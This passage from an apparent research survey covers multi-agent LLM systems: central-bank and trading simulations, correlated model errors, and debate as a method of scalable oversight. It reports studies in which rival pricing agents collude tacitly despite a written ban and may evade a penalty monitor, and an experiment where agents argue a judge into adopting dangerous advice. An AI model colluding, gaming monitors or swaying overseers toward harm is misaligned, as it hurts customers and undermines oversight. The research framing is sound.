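where *w* is the weight it gives to inflation. If the bank raises its rate by *r* points, the inflation gap is 1 − *r*/2 and the unemployment gap is *r*/2, and the total is smallest when *r* = 2*w*.

| | Weight on inflation | Chosen rate | Expected inflation | Expected unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 0.75 | 5.5% | 2.25% | 4.75% |
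| Dove | 0.25 | 4.5% | 2.75% | 4.25% |

As with the hydrogen plant's gas sensors, more data won't settle this disagreement. Choosing the midpoint of 5% means choosing equal weights, which is a decision for the bank or the legislature that set its goals.

Suppose a third agent has the hawk's weights but a different model, in which each point added to the interest rate raises unemployment by 1.5 points. Its best choice is 4.5%, the same as the dove's, so the two would appear to agree in a vote. But good evidence that the effect on unemployment is only half a point would move the third agent to 5.5% and leave the dove at 4.5%. Agents on such a committee should therefore report their forecasts for each option separately from their preferences.

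### A simulated Federal Reserve

*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) simulates the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets the main US interest rate. An analyst agent uses futures prices to work out how likely traders think a rise or a cut is. An economist agent then drafts three options, typically one dovish, one neutral and one hawkish. Three member agents, each modelled on a type of past committee member, read economic indicators, the Beige Book (a report on regional business conditions) and the real members' published rate projections. They then discuss the options and vote.

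The test covered the 16 meetings of 2023 and 2024, at which the committee left the rate unchanged nine times, raised it four times and cut it three times. The best version, whose agents reason in drafts of at most 30 words per step, got 15 of the 16 decisions right (93.75%). Its average error was 0.0156 percentage points, equivalent to one quarter-point miss. It got every direction right, so it must have missed the size of one change. The basic version got 14 right, so the short drafts added one correct decision.

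The baselines are weak. Always predicting no change would have been right at nine of the 16 meetings, while a linear regression predicted the right direction at five and an older machine-learning method at ten. Hou and colleagues also report that their system beat MiniFed, an earlier simulation of the committee, but that comparison used the eight meetings of 2018. Their system got all eight right and MiniFed got six.

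A more demanding baseline would be to pick the outcome that futures prices implied was most likely. This might have done just as well as the agents, which saw those implied probabilities and had economic data up to two days before each meeting, when traders usually have a clear favourite. Hou and colleagues don't report that comparison, or one with the discussion removed. They credit deliberation for the lead over linear regression, but the regression also didn't use GPT-4o or any of the written reports.

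GPT-4o could have seen some of the outcomes in training. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives October 2023 as the end of its training data, and six of the 16 meetings took place before then, including all four rate rises. Hou and colleagues answer that their agents reason from the data of the time, but an agent can do that and still remember the outcome. The ten later meetings are a cleaner test. The committee cut the rate three times and left it alone seven times, and the system got at least nine of the ten decisions right. Memory of the decisions therefore can't explain most of its success, though the market probabilities might.

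Even a perfect score would only show that the agents can predict the committee. If the real committee raised rates too late, an accurate simulation would do the same.

### Hawks and doves in debate

*Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa, 2025) tests a committee of seven GPT-4o mini agents with and without debate. The committee has two hawks and two doves, one of each stronger than the other, and three neutrals. The agents read the Beige Book, recent inflation and unemployment figures and the last two rate decisions, but no market prices. They debate until they are unanimous. If they still disagree after ten rounds, the most popular answer wins.

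From the second round, each agent's instructions include the others' votes, reasons and belief labels, although the title calls the beliefs latent, meaning hidden. In the mathematical model that accompanies the experiment, evidence affects an agent's vote only by shifting an unobserved belief. The experiment doesn't test this, because it doesn't measure whether any such belief shifted.

The researchers chose 60 meetings between 2000 and 2025, of which 30 held the rate, 15 raised it and 15 cut it. They left out meetings whose decision matched the one before or after, which makes the task much harder than predicting a typical meeting. After debate, the committee of agents predicted 31 of the 60 decisions correctly, including seven of the 15 rises and four of the 15 cuts. Always answering "hold" would have got 30 right but missed every rise and cut.

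Debate helped a little. The F1 score, which here measures performance across all three kinds of decision, was 0.476 with debate and 0.415 with a vote on the first answers. Average recall, the share of each kind of decision that the committee got right, averaged over the three kinds, rose from 42.2% to 46.7%. That is equivalent to getting two more rises or cuts right, or four more holds, so changing a few meetings in the sample could have erased the gain.

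By Takano and colleagues' own counts, debate increased the agents' bias towards holding the rate, although they conclude that it reduced it. Of the 420 individual votes, the number for holding rose from 234 before debate to 296 afterwards, as 79 votes moved to "hold" and only 17 moved away from it. Votes for a cut fell from 51 to 28, although a quarter of the real decisions were cuts. Three of the agents are neutral, which makes "hold" the obvious compromise for a hawk and a dove.

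This committee scored far below FedSight AI, but it used a smaller model, was tested on harder meetings and had no market prices to consult. The difference in scores is therefore weak evidence about how either one debates.

### When the disagreement is the answer

A committee has to reduce its members' views to one decision, but a central bank that wants to know how traders will react to a statement may learn more from the spread of their views than from the average. If half the traders think the statement means rates will rise and half think it means rates will fall, their forecasts can average out to no change, which hides the disagreement.

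In *Interpreting the Interpreter*, Collodel (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash simulate 30 traders reading the transcripts of 293 European Central Bank press conferences. The traders differ in their tolerance for risk, their biases (such as overconfidence) and how they interpret statements. They never talk to one another. Each forecasts three-month, two-year and ten-year interest rates, and the standard deviation of the 30 forecasts measures their disagreement. Collodel repeated the simulation ten times per conference, averaged the results and compared them with the gap between the highest and lowest market rates the following day.

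When the simulated traders disagreed more about a conference, larger market swings tended to follow. The rank correlation between disagreement and market swings was 0.38 for three-month rates, 0.53 for two-year rates and 0.46 for ten-year rates. Simpler measures, such as how hard the text is to read or how often it includes words like "possibly", had correlations of at most 0.23. Recent volatility alone explained 25% of the variation in market swings, and adding the simulated disagreement raised this to 38%.

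Gemini's training data could include commentary on most of these conferences, so Collodel separately tested ten held after the training cutoff. The correlation was 0.43, but this figure pools all three periods. Forecasts and market rates both vary more at ten years than at three months, so pooling would produce a positive correlation even if the model couldn't distinguish confusing conferences from clear ones. A test within each period would be more convincing, but it would have only ten observations.

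Because the model invents the traders and writes all their forecasts in one response, it might make up a more varied group when a transcript is ambiguous. To check this, Collodel had it create the traders before it was given the transcript, for a sample of 30 conferences. Ranking the conferences by the new spreads gave an order similar to the original for the shorter periods (correlations of 0.82 and 0.75) and less similar for ten-year rates (0.53).

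A central bank could run the simulation on a draft and reword passages that divide the simulated traders, but this wouldn't help it anticipate shocks from elsewhere. In March 2026, markets moved much more than the traders' disagreement suggested, mainly because a conflict in the Middle East had escalated. Letting the traders debate would probably ruin the measure, since agents that read one another's answers tend to converge.

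### Bulls and bears

Trading systems more often use disagreement to reach a decision. *TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) models a trading firm. Four kinds of analyst agents report on a company's accounts, news, share price and online discussion. A bull agent then argues for buying the shares and a bear agent argues against it. A facilitator picks the side that prevailed, and a trader agent proposes a trade. Three more agents debate the trade's risks before a fund manager agent makes the final decision.

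Xiao and colleagues report that the system returned 23% to 27% on Apple, Google and Amazon shares over the first three months of 2024, while simply holding the shares returned between −5% and 17%. Its Sharpe ratios, which divide the return above that of a safe investment by the volatility, were between 5.6 and 8.2. The researchers describe anything above 3 as excellent, and suggest that the system happened to face few setbacks in those months. They credit the debates for some of its success, but they compared the system only with simple trading rules and did not test it without the debates.

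Later tests were much less favourable. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a reproduction on five shares over a year, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.43 before trading costs and 0.22 after. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues ran TradingAgents and four other systems on GPT-4o in two periods when the market rose by about 13%, one in 2021 and one in late 2024. TradingAgents' return was 50% lower in the second period, which came after GPT-4o's training data ended, and the other systems' returns fell by more.

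The likely reason is that the model had memorised what happened in 2021. GPT-4o and two other models scored 85% to 93% on questions about past prices and market events. When the researchers altered the news and prices that the agents read, TradingAgents still made the same prediction 69% of the time. But as Xu and colleagues point out, a fall in returns doesn't prove memorisation, because market conditions also differ between periods. None of the 18 trading studies they reviewed fully documented whether its models could have had access to the outcomes.

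A rising market can also make agents look skilful. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) found that any similar portfolio would have earned most of the agents' returns. Picking particular shares came close to breaking even for only one model and lost money for the others. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), agents on two models earned as much with no headlines, or with another company's headlines, as with the right ones. Debating the news is unlikely to change the returns of agents that do just as well without it.

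### What the debate adds to a portfolio

*Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (Huang, Alrassan and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of debate in this area. In each of 35 scenarios from 2021 to 2025, agents divided money between shares at the start of a quarter and held the shares until the quarter ended. The study compared a single agent, the average of three specialists' portfolios, and a debate.

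Averaging three specialists returned 4.2% per quarter, about the same as the 4.3% from the single agent with basic instructions. The average of three returned 4.6% when the instructions required causal reasoning and attacks on weak assumptions. Adding a round of criticism, revision and judgement to that version made the portfolios less volatile but tended to lower returns. Some of the reduction in volatility came from holding more cash, which doesn't require a debate. Across the experiments, debating teams beat a portfolio with equal amounts of every share only 33% of the time.

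The agents also became more alike as they talked. In one setup with four agents and five rounds, they first proposed keeping between 10% and 50% of the money in cash and ended between 55% and 61%. All of them finished above the most cautious opening proposal instead of settling on a compromise. One plausible explanation is that caution is easy to defend in a debate, whether or not it improves returns.

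Huang and colleagues then tried to preserve the disagreement. When two agents' portfolios became too similar, the agents had to revise them again under a rule that limited changes to 10%. This raised the Sharpe ratio by 0.14, while milder reminders to stay independent had no measurable effect. The rule worked by limiting how much the debate could influence the agents, so the gain gives little reason to favour debate. It also disappeared when a third agent joined, and it could have been due to chance because the researchers tried several interventions.

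Better arguments didn't lead to higher returns. More detailed instructions raised a model judge's average score for the agents' reasoning from 0.72 to 0.84, but returns stayed about the same. Across 210 runs, the correlation between reasoning scores and returns was 0.03. This correlation is weak evidence on its own, because nearly all the runs scored close to 0.84. But together the two results are a problem for any system whose facilitator picks the side that argued better. Agents that argue from public information may have little to gain, since share prices already reflect most of that information.

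These scenarios may overlap with the model's training data, and the simulation ignored trading costs. The comparison between debating and averaging is more informative than the returns because both methods used the same model and had the same chance of benefiting from memorised data.

### Competitors that stop competing

Agents already trade against one another with real money. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes a market in which 3,505 agents, all running on the same model, spent 21 days trading cryptocurrency for their users. Agents on a committee may make a bad decision if they agree too easily, but customers in a market depend on rival firms' agents not cooperating at all.

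In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put two agents in charge of rival firms that make the same two products. Each round, the agents choose how much to produce, and a product's price falls as total output rises. The agents can't message each other, but they see past prices, quantities and profits and keep notes on their plans.

In the earlier experiment that this one replicates, each product's price was 100 minus half its total output. Each firm could make one product for 40 per unit and the other for 50. If both firms compete, each product sells for about 63 and each firm earns about 1,444 per round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product and leaves the other to its rival, the price rises to 70, customers buy less, and each firm earns 1,800, about 356 more than when they compete.

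The researchers ran 90 simulations under each of three conditions. They scored collusion by how much more the firms specialised, and how much more each product was dominated by a single firm, than under normal competition.

| | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% |
| Written ban in the agents' instructions | 44.4% |
| Automatic monitoring and penalties | 5.6% |

The written ban made little difference, and GPT-5 Mini's average collusion score was higher with the ban than without it. Under the third condition, a program checked the public market data for signs of collusion and issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. Firms could also earn back their good standing.

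A penalty deters collusion if its cost, multiplied by the chance of receiving it, is at least as large as the gain from colluding. In the example, a 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 costs 630, which deters a firm that expects at least a 56% chance of paying it. A 75% fine costs 1,350, which lowers the required chance to 26%. This kind of rule can work even if the agents care only about their profits and not about the ban. Enforcement was still frequent, with 427 fines and at least one warning or penalty in 81 of the 90 runs.

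Using different models for the two firms didn't prevent collusion. Without rules, GPT-5 Mini paired with Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average collusion score of the six combinations. Asaria and colleagues cite related work in which pricing agents kept prices above the competitive level while communicating only through those prices, so a regulator who searched their messages would find no agreement.

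The fall from 50% to 5.6% may overstate how much competition the penalties restored. The monitoring program tracked specialisation and dominance, which the collusion score also measures, so the agents could have learned to avoid the pattern that brought fines while keeping prices high in another way. The firms' total profits fell by only 16%, and the fines may account for part of that. Researchers would have to compare prices with and without the penalties to find out whether customers benefited.

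## Can specialised agents share the same blind spots?

Agents can behave alike without communicating. Rival pricing agents can collude just by watching each other's prices, and agents on a team can make the same mistake because they learned it from the same source. Suppose most published membrane tests used a steady load. The hydrogen company's chemist, engineer and economist agents might then all assume that the varying load from wind power does not affect how long a membrane lasts. The company would see three specialists agree, and the agents would have nothing to debate. A vote would return the same mistake, and Condorcet's theorem about majorities would not apply because it assumes independent errors.

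### Where shared errors come from

The most obvious source of shared blind spots is using one base model for several roles. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) gave GPT-5.5 Chat the roles of sceptic, advocate and domain expert, asked each whether the same evidence supported a claim, and had them debate for two rounds. On six sets of questions, the correlation between the advocate's errors and the domain expert's ranged from 0.67 to 0.93. A correlation of 0 means that two agents' errors coincide only as often as expected by chance, and 1 means that they err on exactly the same questions. Some of this similarity may come from the debate, but it also persisted when Ji changed the agents' instructions. The team got 49 of 120 test questions wrong with the original instructions and with all seven rewrites.

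The sceptic was more independent on some sets, where its correlation with the advocate fell as low as 0.29. Telling an agent to look for faults therefore seems to change its mistakes more than giving it a field of expertise does. But the sceptic had little influence on the result because the other two agents could outvote it.

Different models can share errors because their developers train them on much of the same public text. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, 87% of them on average chose the same wrong option. This agreement doesn't prove that the models copied a mistake from a shared text, since a tempting wrong option might fool people too.

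Similar training methods and model designs may matter as well. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) showed models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and made them choose A, B, C or D after each one. No choice was correct, but some pairs of models agreed more often than their individual letter preferences would explain. The highest correlation for any pair was 0.35. Shared factual knowledge can't explain this agreement, but shared training text still could, because it might teach models similar ways of responding to nonsense.

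Agents can also share blind spots because they use the same document or tool. Even programs written separately can fail on the same inputs. In 1986, Knight and Leveson asked 27 programmers to write the same missile-defence program separately, and the programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with agents running on models from several developers. When the researchers ran 48 working programs on a million inputs, at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 that independence would predict.

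The most common fault came from a shared misconception. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many used the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Other faults came from the specification, which left open how to measure an angle. An unclear document can mislead any agent that reads it, whatever model the agent runs on.

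### How often do models make the same mistake?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest measurement of shared errors, covering more than 350 models. It uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and looks only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by both being right.

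| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The last column is a low baseline because it assumes that every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen. The models exceed this baseline, which shows that their errors are far from random, but it doesn't show that models are more alike than people would be.

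More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues estimate that on HELM, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time when both are wrong. Sharing a company adds only about two percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company added about seven points and sharing an architecture about eight. Mistakes in the answer keys may explain part of the effect of accuracy, since good models would all give the true answer and be marked wrong.

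Models with different names and developers may still not be independent. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. The researchers also used one model to mark another's answers, and found that the marking model overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

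Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether asking many times could overcome such errors. They collected 25 answers to each question from each of five open models and combined them by five rules, including majority voting and weighting by confidence. The 335 yes-or-no questions covered facts, common sense, very hard academic problems and forecasts of events after the models' training. No rule consistently improved accuracy. For GPT-OSS-20B, majority voting raised accuracy on the factual questions from 74% to 80% but lowered it on common sense from 63% to 39%. On the forecasts, every rule did about as well as tossing a coin.

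The hard academic questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, and every model got fewer than 30% of them right, which is worse than guessing. This overstates how misguided the models are, because the exam's makers had screened out questions that leading models could answer. Each set also had at most 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

These results are compatible with those of Choi and colleagues, whose identical agents did better when they voted. Both can be true because extra votes help only when a model's most common answer is right. Raising a model's temperature makes its output more random but rarely changes its most common answer. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0, the most common answer changed in only 2.9% of cases.

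### What five correlated opinions are worth

A formula from survey statistics converts correlated opinions into an equivalent number of independent ones. Suppose *n* agents estimate the life of a membrane, their errors all have the same variance *σ*², and every pair of errors has correlation *r*. The variance of the error in their average is

*σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*.

For *m* independent estimates it would be *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of opinions:

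*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With *r* at 0.35, five agents count as 5/2.4, or about 2.1, independent opinions. Ten count as about 2.4 and a hundred as about 2.8, and the total can't exceed 1/*r*, or about 2.9, however many agents there are. By the same formula, Ji's three roles on one model count as between 1.1 and 1.4 opinions, depending on the question set.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a more varied panel. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Its majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two other sets of questions, the panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine judges gave the same answer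 to 319 of the first 1,000 questions, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Independent judges of the same quality would almost never have all given the same wrong answer.

Kohli estimated that ten people would count as four to six independent judges on the same questions. This estimate probably exaggerates the difference between people and models. For each question, Kohli drew ten human answers at random from a pool of 100, which removes any habits that particular people share across questions. Kohli also treated the majority answer from that pool as the correct one.

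*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the effective number describes how much averaging reduces error and doesn't directly give the accuracy of a vote. A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a system for labelling products in online shops, uses 21 judges with an effective number of only about 2.6, but the panel outperforms every individual judge.

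### When every agent is wrong

Some methods of combining agents, such as a vote, a judge or a program that sends each question to one model, pick one agent's answer, so they must be wrong whenever every agent is wrong. The share of questions on which this happens is the team's all-wrong rate. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) uses this rate to set a ceiling on accuracy. If all the agents are wrong on 5% of questions, no way of choosing among their answers can be right more than 95% of the time.

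When the all-wrong rate is low, a team could score higher than its best model, but it may fail to pick the right answer from those its models give. On the Colombian law questions, at least one of the 15 models was right 98.4% of the time, so the all-wrong rate was 1.6%. The best model alone scored 90.5%, but a majority vote of all 15 scored only 84.3%.

Designers usually measure how similar their agents are in pairs, but pairwise correlation can't reveal the all-wrong rate. Suppose two teams face four equally common types of yes-or-no question:

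| Type of question | Who is wrong in Team A | Who is wrong in Team B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | All three agents |
| 2 | Engineer and economist | Chemist |
| 3 | Chemist and economist | Engineer |
| 4 | Chemist and engineer | Economist |

In both teams, each agent is wrong half the time, and any two agents are wrong together a quarter of the time. That is the rate expected by chance, so the correlation between any two agents' errors is zero. But all three agents are wrong together 0% of the time in Team A and 25% of the time in Team B. If their errors were fully independent, the rate would be 12.5%.

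The teams also differ in ways that pairwise measurements would not reveal. Team A is always right when its agents are unanimous, while Team B is always wrong. Yet a majority vote is right only 25% of the time in Team A and 75% in Team B. Team A has the higher potential accuracy because at least one of its agents always has the right answer, but it needs a way to identify that agent.

Chen measured how often 67 models from 21 developers all failed the same problem in a set of 330 mathematics problems. This happened on 17 problems (5.2%), whereas a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, and a faulty answer key or marking program would also make every model appear wrong on the same problem.

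The form of the question made a large difference. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was always right. When Chen removed the options from 79 such questions and had the models write their own answers, there were ten that none of the models got right. One lucky guess can keep a multiple-choice question out of the all-wrong count, but it doesn't help a team that can't tell which answer is right. Multiple-choice tests may therefore make a team look safer than it would be on open questions like those about the hydrogen plant.

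The ceiling doesn't apply to methods that create a new answer. If one agent's estimate of a membrane's life is too high and another's is too low, their average can be right. A debate can also produce an answer that no agent gave at first, but this is less likely when all the agents start from the same mistake, because none of them has a reason to challenge it.

### How debate can strengthen a shared error

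When most agents share a mistake, the few that don't are under pressure to adopt it. Hu points out in *One Axis, No Brake* that a filter could block the revisions that abandon a right answer and keep those that correct a wrong one only if it knew which original answers were right, and a system with that knowledge would hardly need the other agents.

Hu tested how well signals such as a model's confidence and its internal activity distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89 across six model families. A filter set to catch about 95% of harmful revisions also blocked most of the useful ones.

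This matters most on questions that mislead many models. On a set of questions about popular misconceptions, groups that began mostly right reached the right consensus 71–100% of the time, depending on the run, compared with 0–32% for groups that began mostly wrong. Increasing the group from six agents to 24 made no difference. These were mostly small models, and in the basic experiment they saw each other's votes but not the reasons behind them. The results may therefore understate how well debate works when an agent can produce a new fact. A new fact would also help a filter by giving the system another way to judge whether the first answer was right.

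Debate can also lead a judge to accept something it would have rejected alone. In *When Debate Amplifies Risk*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents 100 questions and a mixture of safe and dangerous advice from web documents. The agents debated what to recommend, and a judge model decided. The researchers kept the documents the same and changed only who argued for the dangerous advice and how. The figures below are for agents running on a DeepSeek model.

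| Condition | Dangerous advice adopted, three agents | Five agents | Five agents, protected judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral debate | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Most agents support the dangerous advice | 68% | 100% | 2% |
| A supporter has a senior title | 14% | 86% | 0% |
| Supporters sound certain | 33% | 100% | 0% |

The researchers assigned agents to argue for the dangerous advice, so the experiment tests the judge more than it shows how agents come to share an error. But agents that shared a mistake would form the same kind of majority. This is an agreement trap, in which a team that began with some right answers settles on a wrong one. GPT-4o and two Qwen models were about as easy to sway.

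The protected judge read the documents and committed to a decision before it saw the debate. A program then removed names, titles and expressions of certainty from the transcript, and the judge could change its decision only if the debate contained evidence it hadn't considered. The early commitment provided most of the protection. In a separate test, leaving it out raised the worst adoption rate from 5% to 16%. Telling the judge to resist social pressure was no substitute, because it left 81% of the judge's outputs unusable.

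However, a model working alone had rejected the dangerous advice in all 100 cases. The protected judge did well mainly by keeping the answer it would have given without debate. If the judge shared the agents' mistake from the start, committing early would make that mistake harder to correct.

### Do different model families help?

The usual remedy is to use models from different developers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) says that studies credit this for debate's gains more consistently than any other factor. Four measurements show that errors are less correlated between model families than within them, though the size of the difference varies. The last two columns apply the formula for the effective number of opinions to a team of five.

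| | Correlation within families | Correlation across families | Five from one family count as | Five from different families count as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SynthAVE*, product labels | 0.53 | 0.34 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true or false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Chen, mixed benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

In every case, replacing a single-family team with a mixed one adds at most half an independent opinion. Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between a Claude and a Gemini model.

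The second row comes from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, who explain why lower correlation may not prevent many mistakes. Suppose one checker wrongly accepts a false claim with probability *p*₁ and another with probability *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*. The chance that both accept it is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

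If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, they both accept the same false claim 4% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 9.8%. Using checkers from different model families, with a correlation of 0.26, lowers it to 8.2%. Halving each checker's error rate while the correlation stays at 0.36 helps much more, lowering it to 4.2%.

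Gorbett and colleagues found the same pattern in 15 open models. They used simple programs called probes to read each model's judgment of a claim from its internal activity. With one kind of probe, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another kind, same-family pairs accepted 8.4% and mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9%.

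Mixing different models can also add a weaker one to the team. Chen formed all 455 teams of three from 15 models, and on the harder questions the teams' majority votes scored an average of ten points lower than their best members did alone. When Chen chose models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points.

Tests of debate have also produced inconsistent results for teams that mix different models. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested two pairings of small models, and the mixed team did worse than a team made up only of the better model in six of eight comparisons. But a team of Llama and Ministral scored 62.0% on hard arithmetic problems, compared with 39.3% and 20.7% for the two single-model teams. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found no substantial gain from mixing in most cases. Mixed teams can also lose some of their variety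 as they talk. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), agents from five model families produced less varied writing when they debated than when they voted, although its quality was higher.

Which model takes which role may matter too. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites a small test in which a team improved when its stronger model checked the weaker one's plans and got worse when the two swapped roles. Using one model in all three roles brought no improvement.

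A varied team can help even when its members' errors are far from independent. Ron and colleagues combined their 48 programs in every group of three and used the majority answer. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for one program to 131 for three. One very bad program accounts for more than half of the 387, so the gain for a typical program is smaller. But 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The worst groups failed 419 times because most of their programs shared a fault.

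*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) argues for varying the architecture as well, for example by adding systems that combine neural networks with formal logic. These might fail in more distinct ways than several similar models do, but the paper gives no measurements to show this. For now, a designer can test candidate models on questions like those the team will face, and choose ones that are about equally accurate but fail on different questions.

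### Separate evidence and separate first answers

Giving agents different evidence can expose an error that different models would all accept if they relied on the same source. Suppose a durability database is wrong about one membrane in ten. Every agent that consults it will probably be wrong about the same membranes. An agent using maintenance records that are also wrong one time in ten, but for unrelated reasons, would contradict the database in nine out of ten of the cases where the database is wrong. The company would then know to investigate.

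Ji recommends giving agents different evidence or tools but did not test this. The evidence has to come from separate origins, because a handbook and a database may both repeat the same original test. Splitting evidence also makes it easier for agents to miss information that other agents have, as the teams in HiddenBench often did. A sensible compromise is to have agents investigate different sources, then list everything relevant they found before arguing for an answer.

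Designers can also have agents answer alone before any discussion. This preserves right answers that a majority might otherwise suppress and shows how much the team agreed before its members influenced one another. Hu's results suggest that showing agents the full range of first answers is also worthwhile. Models abandoned right answers about 2.2 times as often when all the other agents they saw were wrong as when the others were divided.

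Keeping agents apart can't remove errors they already share. Kohli's nine judges never communicated, and neither did the models that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues polled. Agents working alone can also drift in the same direction. Fadel et al. (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, therefore compare each discussion with a run in which the same agents work alone for the same number of rounds. Without that comparison, a researcher might attribute a change to the discussion when it would have happened anyway.

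### Checks from outside the team

An external check can reveal a mistake that every agent makes, which no vote can do. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that extra attempts help in mathematics and programming because a proof checker or a test can reject the wrong ones. But a checker can only select a right answer if some agent produces one. On school competition problems where a model's most common answer was wrong, that answer made up 65–87% of its wrong attempts, depending on the model. If every attempt fails the check, the team at least knows not to trust its consensus.

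Researchers can detect some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked pairs of models separately about two claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. Depending on the data, this check exposed 30–78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers. In the remaining cases, the models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. Those answers are consistent, so the check can't distinguish them from correct ones.

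The hydrogen agents' mistake could pass that test. If all three believe that wind power doesn't affect membranes, they will reject any claim that it does, and their answers won't contradict one another. An experiment could expose the mistake, but the agents might design it with a steady load because they see no reason to vary the power. The company could guard against this by requiring every test to reproduce the plant's operating conditions, including any the agents think don't matter.

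## How does debate as a method of oversight work?

The hydrogen company can insist on a realistic test only if somebody there knows what one involves. If its agents come to know far more about membranes than its engineers do, the engineers may be unable to tell a good recommendation from one that only sounds good. Developers have the same problem when they train a model by rewarding the answers people prefer, because the model may learn to sound right instead of being right. Researchers call the task of supervising such systems scalable oversight. A proof checker or an experiment can sometimes help, but as *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out, many tasks are described so vaguely that a person has to judge the result.

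*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having a second AI look for flaws in the first one's answer. The second AI might invent a flaw, so the first must be able to reply, and the second to answer that reply. They continue until they reach a point that a person can judge.

### The rules of the game

In the game that Irving and colleagues describe, two AIs each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), so neither AI has a reason to cover up the other's mistakes. The developer trains both AIs by having them play many times. After training, people can use the AIs' opening answers without running a debate.

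Suppose the question is where someone should go on holiday. One AI, Alice, answers Alaska, and another, Bob, answers Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge now only has to decide whether the passport would arrive in time, not compare beaches and weather. If Alice switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would lose, because Bali had already beaten her first answer.

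The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the best strategy for both AIs is to be honest. Irving and colleagues say that experiments are needed to show whether the claim holds in any particular setting.

### Narrowing a dispute to one number

One of their examples is counting prime numbers, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice says there are 26. She has to split the range in half and give counts for the two halves that add up to 26, so at least one count must be wrong. Bob points to a wrong count, and Alice has to split that half the same way.

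| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 1 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 |
| 91 | 1 | 0 |

After six splits, Alice has to defend the claim that 91 is prime. The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13 and rules for Bob. Apart from that, the judge only has to check some additions. A range of a billion numbers would take about 30 splits.

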